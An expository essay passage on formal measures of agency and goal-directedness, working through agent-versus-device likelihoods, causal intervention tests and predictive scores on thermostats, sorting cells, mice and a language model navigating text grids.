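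Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. For the Go program AlphaGo, a description in terms of wants is more useful. A mechanical description of its network is mostly a very long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and lets a beginner predict how the game will probably end. List treats this kind of usefulness as at least good evidence that a system is an agent, which is a weaker claim than defining agency by it.

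### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. A "device" description is a rule that links what a system senses to what it does. An "agent" description is a goal, and it predicts that the system will usually make the best available move towards that goal. Let G be the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, and D its probability under the device descriptions. If both kinds start with equal odds, then

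P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

This test was tried on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device description, each move depends on the previous move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle, which makes 24 possible situations. In the agent description, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. The device description starts by giving each of the four moves a chance of 1/4 in every situation, then improves with experience. If the triangle keeps going left in the same situation, the chance of left rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7, so a system that always reacts in the same way soon becomes easy to predict.

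The table gives the loss for each description, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. A lower loss means a better prediction.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning at every wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

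For the direct path, the losses differ by 6.85. That path is therefore e<sup>6.85</sup>, or about 940, times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions, and P(agent) is 0.999. The roundabout path also counts as an agent's, because few devices would have found the blue balloon at all.

The calculation allows only two options, agent or device, so it classifies the random path as a device's with a probability of 0.92, although neither description predicts the path well. The result also depends on which goals are listed. One might say that the triangle in the second row wants to avoid walls, but the list contained only balloons. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The calculation classified it as a device until Orseau and colleagues added agents that can switch goals, which reduced the agent loss from 92.14 to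 30.30.

The result also depends on the observer's computing power. An observer with unlimited time could write one device program that works out the best moves for any goal. Apart from the fixed length this program adds, the device description would then do as well as the agent description for every agent. Describing a system by its goals is therefore most useful to observers who can't calculate everything.

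The thermostat is on what Orseau and colleagues call the "knife edge". The descriptions "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally long and predict the same behaviour.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Testing for agency therefore means looking beyond what a system actually does. They give the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but we don't think it is trying to. It isn't an agent by their definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

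Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can aim left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it aimed for with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it aims left, the chance is 0.30. If an experimenter either moves the cheese so that q is 0.1 or makes the ice so slippery that p is 0.25, aiming left becomes the better choice, with a chance of 0.70. A mouse passes the test if it switches to aiming left after enough trials to learn about the change.

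Further experiments can separate the mouse's end from its means. If the experimenter makes the cheese arrive regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse has no reason to keep adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that draws such conclusions from a full set of experiments, and prove it correct under certain assumptions.

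The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say the same of most AI systems trained by reward. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer adapts.

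A small change to the thermostat would reverse this result. Suppose we add an instruction to swap its "on" and "off" rules if the room gets colder for ten minutes after it switches on. The thermostat would then adapt to the cooler without help from its designers. It could do so only because they foresaw this particular change, but people also adapt only to some changes. The test therefore needs a stated range of changes before we can use it to decide whether a system is an agent.

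MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, raise a related difficulty. The causal test requires us to label some variables as "mechanisms", which determine how other variables behave, but it doesn't define a mechanism, so the same device can pass or fail depending on how we label its variables. If we label the choice between heater and cooler as a mechanism, the improved thermostat changes its policy and passes. If we instead treat that choice as one more thing the thermostat detects, the thermostat has a single fixed policy that covers both cases, and it fails.

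### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

MacDermott and colleagues return to Dennett's idea of prediction and give a score in place of a yes or no. They ask how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n actions, the score is

max<sub>β</sub> E[ln p<sub>β</sub>(a)] + ln n,

where E is the average over what the system actually does, and p<sub>β</sub>(a) is the predicted probability of action *a*. This probability is proportional to e<sup>βU(a)</sup>, where U(a) is how well the action serves the goal. The number β represents how reliably the system pursues the goal. When β is 0, the prediction is random, and when β is very large, the system almost always makes the best choice. We use whichever β predicts best, so incompetent agents can still get a positive score.

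Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best β makes the predicted probability 0.8 too, and the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2 = 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely it is that the behaviour is unrelated to the cheese.

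We can apply this to a thermostat in a room that is too cold as often as it is too warm. A working thermostat always makes the choice that brings the room closer to a comfortable temperature, so it scores 0.69 for comfort. If it breaks and leaves the heating always on, it makes the right choice only half the time, and its score for comfort falls to 0. But the broken thermostat scores 0.69 for the goal of making the room as hot as possible.

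The score has some sensible properties. It is always zero for a goal that the system can't affect. It also tends to be lower for goals that are easy to reach, since reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. MacDermott and colleagues tested the effect of target size with the best policy for reaching a target on a small grid. The score for the stated goal was 37.8 when the target was one square and 18.9 when it was four squares long. These totals are higher than 0.69 because they add up many choices.

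### The verdict on a sorting cell

Nobody seems to have applied these tests to cell-view sorting, but the bubble rule is simple enough for us to apply them by hand. Under this rule, a cell swaps with a neighbour when the two are out of order.

To apply the causal test, suppose we alter the program so that when a cell's rule calls for a swap with its left neighbour, the cell swaps with its right neighbour instead. In the list 7, 5, 9, the rule calls for the 5 to swap with the 7, but the 5 swaps with the 9, giving 7, 9, 5. Its left neighbour is still larger, so the rule calls for a left swap again. The cell fails the test because its rule has no step that checks the result.

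The agent and device descriptions of the cell do about equally well, as they do for the thermostat. Giving the cell the goal of having no larger value on its left and no smaller one on its right predicts its swaps, but only restates its rule.

The score that MacDermott and colleagues propose is more informative because we can calculate it for several goals. At the start of a run, when the values and algotypes are still in random order, a bubble cell in the middle of a mixed list either swaps with its left neighbour or leaves it in place. The table compares the immediate effect of the cell's choice with that of the alternative on three measures from the sorting study.

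| Supposed goal | Cell's choice is better | No difference | Cell's choice is worse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer inversions | always | never | never | 0.69 |
| Higher sortedness | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.09 |
| More clustering by algotype | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 0 |

For sortedness, the cell makes the better choice three times as often as the worse one, so the best prediction gives the better choice a probability of 3/4. The score is then

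½ ln ¾ + ⅓ ln ½ + ⅙ ln ¼ + ln 2 = 0.09.

For these scores, we can use the whole list to predict the cell's behaviour. If we knew only whether the pair was in order, the score for sortedness would rise to 0.69, because swapping an out-of-order pair raises sortedness on average. The score for clustering would still be 0.

That score of zero counts against Levin's description of clustering as an intrinsic motivation, at least for a single cell at the start of a run. The cell's choices promote clustering no more than coin tosses would. Once the cells have begun to move, algotype and position become related, and the score might become positive, but a difference in speed between the algotypes could also cause a positive score.

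Levin's own standard is more favourable to the cell. *From reinforcement learning to agency* (Seifert, Sealander and colleagues, 2024), which Levin co-wrote, estimates a system's agency by asking which model best enables an observer to predict and control it. If we change a bubble cell's number from 5 to 90, it will settle in a different place without any change to its rule. This is much like resetting a thermostat, so the two belong at about the same place on Levin's spectrum of persuadability.

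### Does the array or the programmer do better?

The array as a whole also fails the causal test, since 100 fixed rules together make one fixed rule. If the cells did adapt, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm would probably merge them into a single agent, because it can't separate agents that share a goal. It makes this mistake with a person and their robot assistant.

The intentional stance is more useful for the array than for the cell. If we treat sorted order as the array's goal, we can predict the final list without following about 2,475 swaps, and that the array will sort itself again if someone disturbs it. We can't predict which swap comes next. A mathematician could get the same predictions from the fact that every swap removes an inversion, but most people would find the goal easier to use.

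The programmers do best on the causal test, because Zhang and colleagues would have written different rules if they had known that swaps would go the wrong way. The cell and its programmers together therefore pass the test for sorting, as the thermostat does with its designers.

By the causal test, clustering was nobody's goal. Zhang and colleagues didn't choose the rules to produce clusters and would have had no reason to change the rules if no clusters had formed.

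### Does any behaviour fit some goal?

According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, results like these vary because we can't measure agency without first making choices that the system doesn't settle for us. Together these choices make up a "reference frame". One of them is the boundary between the system and its surroundings. The other three are:

- **The source of action.** When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we could describe falling over as something the wall does, but the cause lies outside it. Where we locate the cause depends on which variables we include.
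- **The goal.** We could say that a rock's goal is to roll downhill, or to convince everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle for ruling such goals out.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change of rule counts.

The goal is the hardest of these to settle. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that every behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, because no action is then better than any other.

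The score described above deals with this case by giving the goal zero. The goal fits everything a system does, but someone who assumes that all outcomes are equally good can only predict random behaviour. However, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for another trivial goal, that of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against including a system's own actions in its goal, and note that measuring a language model's goals by the text it produces would not be very informative. Orseau and colleagues' most general version limits this problem by giving complicated goals a low probability from the start.

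Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, see a more basic difficulty, which is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. It may also have learned to look for yellow things and have no idea of cheese. Offering the mouse bread or a yellow brick could rule out some of these alternatives, but no finite series of experiments will rule out all of them. They conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

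They also point out that most measures assume a single agent in surroundings that do not respond to it strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Treating all 100 cells of a sorting array as separate agents would raise the same problem.

Observers who use the same frame get the same answer about whether a system is an agent, so they can't apply the label at will. Once we have chosen the variables, for example, arithmetic determines whether the bubble cell scores 0.69 or 0. Similarly, everyone can agree that a train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track. The comparison with physics is limited, though, because physicists have exact rules for converting measurements from one frame to another, while *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* offers none. The paper also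 leaves the exact definition of a frame and a formal proof of its main claim to later work.

### Testing a trained model

An AI model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it isn't pursuing the goal. In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes. They first used controlled tasks to estimate a language model's abilities, then compared its performance on a larger task with the best it could have achieved with those abilities.

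In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run.

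The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who watched only the runs with a door could not have known that the model was drawn to keys even when there was no door to open.

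To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a small separate network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The network identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions but was less accurate with walls. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9 percent were right on the reconstructed map. They take this as evidence that many of the model's failures came from representing the grid inaccurately rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

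This comparison needs a baseline, because two of the four possible moves in an open grid often lead towards the goal, so many wrong moves would look right on an inaccurate map by chance. The researchers could repeat the comparison with maps reconstructed from unrelated runs. There is also reason to doubt that the model uses the reconstructed map. Averaged over the grid sizes, 87 percent of the model's moves were right on the real grid, but only 82.5 percent were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced a blurred position to a single square. The fit improved when they allowed several possible positions, though this also gives each move more chances to count as right.

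The researchers also altered the model's internal activity to see whether its moves would change. Changing one layer at the places where they had read the map had no effect, and changing all layers did, but only at certain points in the text. So the evidence that the model acts on this map is still mostly correlational.

In this study, the effects of the moves never changed. An experimenter could instead tell the model that "up" now moves it down and see whether it adjusts. The model could adapt through the text it reads even though its weights stay fixed, so a fixed program of this kind might pass the causal test.

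### Can behaviour ever be enough?

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* calls purely behavioural tests circular. If we infer agency only from behaviour, we end up defining agency by behaviour, even though behaviour can mislead us about what is happening inside the system.

It can be hard to identify a system's goal by examining its internals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another network to tell from their weights which task each had learned. It did no better than chance. They argue that networks can pursue the same goal in so many different ways that the goal leaves no common trace. That may be too strong a conclusion from one experiment on raw weights, since Arghal and colleagues recovered useful information from a model's activity while it worked.

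We can sometimes infer what a system contains from how it behaves. Adlam and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Jonathan Richens and others that any system able to carry out long, goal-directed tasks in complex surroundings must in effect contain an accurate predictive model of those surroundings, however it was built. Adlam and colleagues add that a table listing the best action for every situation would be far too large for any realistic agent. This connects behavioural tests with the sense of agency that involves beliefs and desires. The proof doesn't apply to the thermostat or the sorting cell, whose tasks are simple enough to need no such model.

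Theorists who base agency on self-maintenance reject behavioural tests for a different reason. A system could pass all of them and still have nothing at stake. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) likewise describes AI systems as artefacts that generally behave like humans but do not inherently possess agency.

A formal measure can capture part of what these theorists want if we choose the system's own survival as the goal. A bacterium that swims towards food would then have a positive score, while a thermostat whose switching doesn't affect its own survival would score zero. But if we count a flat battery as ceasing to exist, a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger in time would also score well, even though it makes none of its own parts. To exclude it, we would have to examine how the system produces and repairs itself.

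### What the tests say about computation

None of these tests requires an agent to do anything uncomputable. The thermostat fails the causal test because its rule cannot adjust when the effects of its actions change, and one more instruction can fix that. The same is true of the sorting cell, which could check after each swap whether it had moved in the intended direction and reverse its rule if not. If adapting in this way makes something an agent, some algorithms are agents.

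The most general version of Orseau and colleagues' measuring method is uncomputable. It considers every computable device and every computable goal, which amounts to running Hutter's AIXI in reverse. No program can carry it out exactly, even when the system under test is a thermostat. In practice, we have to use a shorter list of goals and rules and accept that the result depends on which ones we choose.

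Behavioural tests can't settle whether a computation might reproduce an agent's behaviour without being an agent, because a perfect simulation would get the same result as the original on every test. Someone who thinks agency also requires a self-maintaining body can still use the tests to find out what a system pursues and how reliably, but will need other evidence to decide whether it is an agent.
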